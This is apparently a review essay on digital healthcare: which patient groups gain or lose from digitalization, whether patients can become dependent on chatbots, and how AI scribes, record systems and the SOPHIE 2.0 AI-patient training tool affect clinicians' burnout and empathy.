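*The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice*, a review of GPs' views, found that they worried most about patients who are older, poorer, rural or unused to technology, and consistently thought these groups would benefit less from digitalization. They described "digital queues" that younger and better-off patients get through more easily. These are doctors' impressions, but the review also cites research finding that digital tools tend to reinforce existing inequalities unless services try to include people.

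In Ladds and colleagues' review, some patients with long-term or mental health conditions missed the body language of a face-to-face visit, or struggled with the digital system just when their health was getting worse. Some then sought help less often. A familiar doctor probably matters most to patients with these conditions. GPs in one study said that a telephone call usually starts with a physical symptom, and that it takes a few more questions to find out that the patient is very worried. They found this easier with patients they knew.

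People who never use the technology can also lose out. Swedish GPs in the same review, who described digital care as a "stressful time thief", feared that very easy access would fill their day with minor ailments and leave less time for older people with several illnesses.

There is less evidence about patients who don't speak the main language well. A chatbot that can switch languages might serve them better than a receptionist who can't, but this is conjecture. The AMIE study left such patients out, so its results can't be used to test the idea.

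The clearest case for a gain is among patients who live far from their GP, because a call saves them the journey. One Australian patient said they probably saw the same GP more often since appointments moved to the telephone. Patients in Norway's most remote areas had only 49% of their consultations with their regular GP, compared with 68% in the most central areas, so a remote link to that GP could help them most. But they may not like it, since the patients in the Scottish survey who found telephone calls less empathic were mainly rural.

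People who feel ashamed may gain too, since some evidence suggests that people disclose more to a machine that can't judge them. How much this helps depends on whether anyone acts on what they disclose, and on whether they trust the machine to keep it private, which many of AMIE's patients did not. The AMIE and PreA studies both excluded people with mental health problems, so they can't show whether patients facing that stigma would disclose more.

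These groups overlap. A housebound woman with heart failure and poor eyesight may be glad to avoid the journey but unable to use the app. A telephone call from her own GP would spare her the journey without requiring her to use the app.

### Can patients become dependent on a chatbot?

A patient who finds a chatbot comforting may come to rely on it, and might then see less of other people or put off seeing a clinician. There is little evidence on this from healthcare. Average use in the Therabot trial works out at only about 13 minutes a day, but that could include a few people who used it for hours every night. The trial's four weeks were also too short to show whether a habit becomes a problem.

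Time spent is also a poor measure of dependence. Ladds and colleagues describe frequent users of an online consultation platform, many of them with complex or mental health conditions, who kept coming back because they felt nobody had dealt with their problem. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a sign of unmet need. Better signs of dependence would be that a patient is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, or cancels appointments because the chatbot feels like enough. Any estimate of how often health chatbots cause either is still conjecture.

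### What digital work does to clinicians

Clinicians who struggle with their record systems tend to be more burnt out. Abou Hashish cites a review of 29 studies in which poor usability and time spent on records were the strongest predictors of stress and burnout. This association doesn't prove that the systems cause burnout, since exhausted clinicians may also take longer over their records.

Some researchers propose a condition called digital compassion fatigue, in which constantly caring for patients through screens leaves clinicians emotionally numb and less able to empathise. This is still a hypothesis. Abou Hashish reviewed 41 sources and found no validated way to measure the condition, and no evidence that it is separate from ordinary compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from caring for people who suffer.

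AI scribes may relieve some of the strain. The UCLA trial found modest improvements in burnout, but *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of six studies, found that burnout stayed the same even though clinicians spent less time on notes. It also found that notes sometimes got 30 to 50 words longer. The extra length is trivial in one note, but it adds up if the next clinician has to read dozens.

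It is reasonable to fear that clinicians will lose the skill of empathy if AI writes their kind words, since editing a sympathetic message gives a doctor little practice at responding to someone who is crying in front of her. But a doctor who reads good drafts every day might also pick up better phrases. Neither Abou Hashish nor Horvath and Lorincz report measurements of clinicians' skill before and after they start using AI drafts, so both effects are conjecture for now.

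AI can also give clinicians practice in talking with patients. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of SOPHIE 2.0, a website where clinicians talk to an animated AI patient and then get feedback on how well they empowered the patient, gave explicit information and showed empathy. Its 24 scenarios range from heart disease to newborn care. Fifty-nine people, mostly practising clinicians, completed two conversations each. Another AI model scored the transcripts, and its overall scores correlated with human raters' at 0.76.

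The average overall score rose from 0.403 in the first conversation to 0.471 in the second. Empathy improved, but explicitness did not detectably change. Because there was no control group, the improvement can't be attributed to the training, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. People who had taken communication training before the study scored only 0.042 higher than people who hadn't, whereas the average gain between the two conversations was 0.068. Some of that gain probably came from learning what the system scores highly.

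It is also unclear how real the practice feels. Of the participants, 69% said they had felt genuine empathy during the conversations, and 66% found talking to AI less stressful than talking to a person. The paper also states that nearly half found it hard to feel real empathy with an AI patient, but this seems to be a misreading of the 47% who *disagreed* that it was hard. The rest agreed or were neutral.

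In a randomised trial, practising with an earlier version of SOPHIE improved how clinicians talked about serious illness. That version had only one scenario, an older woman with advanced cancer, and neither study shows whether real patients noticed a change. Patients did not notice one after clinicians took the EMPathicO course, but SOPHIE might do better because it gives clinicians feedback on their own conversations.
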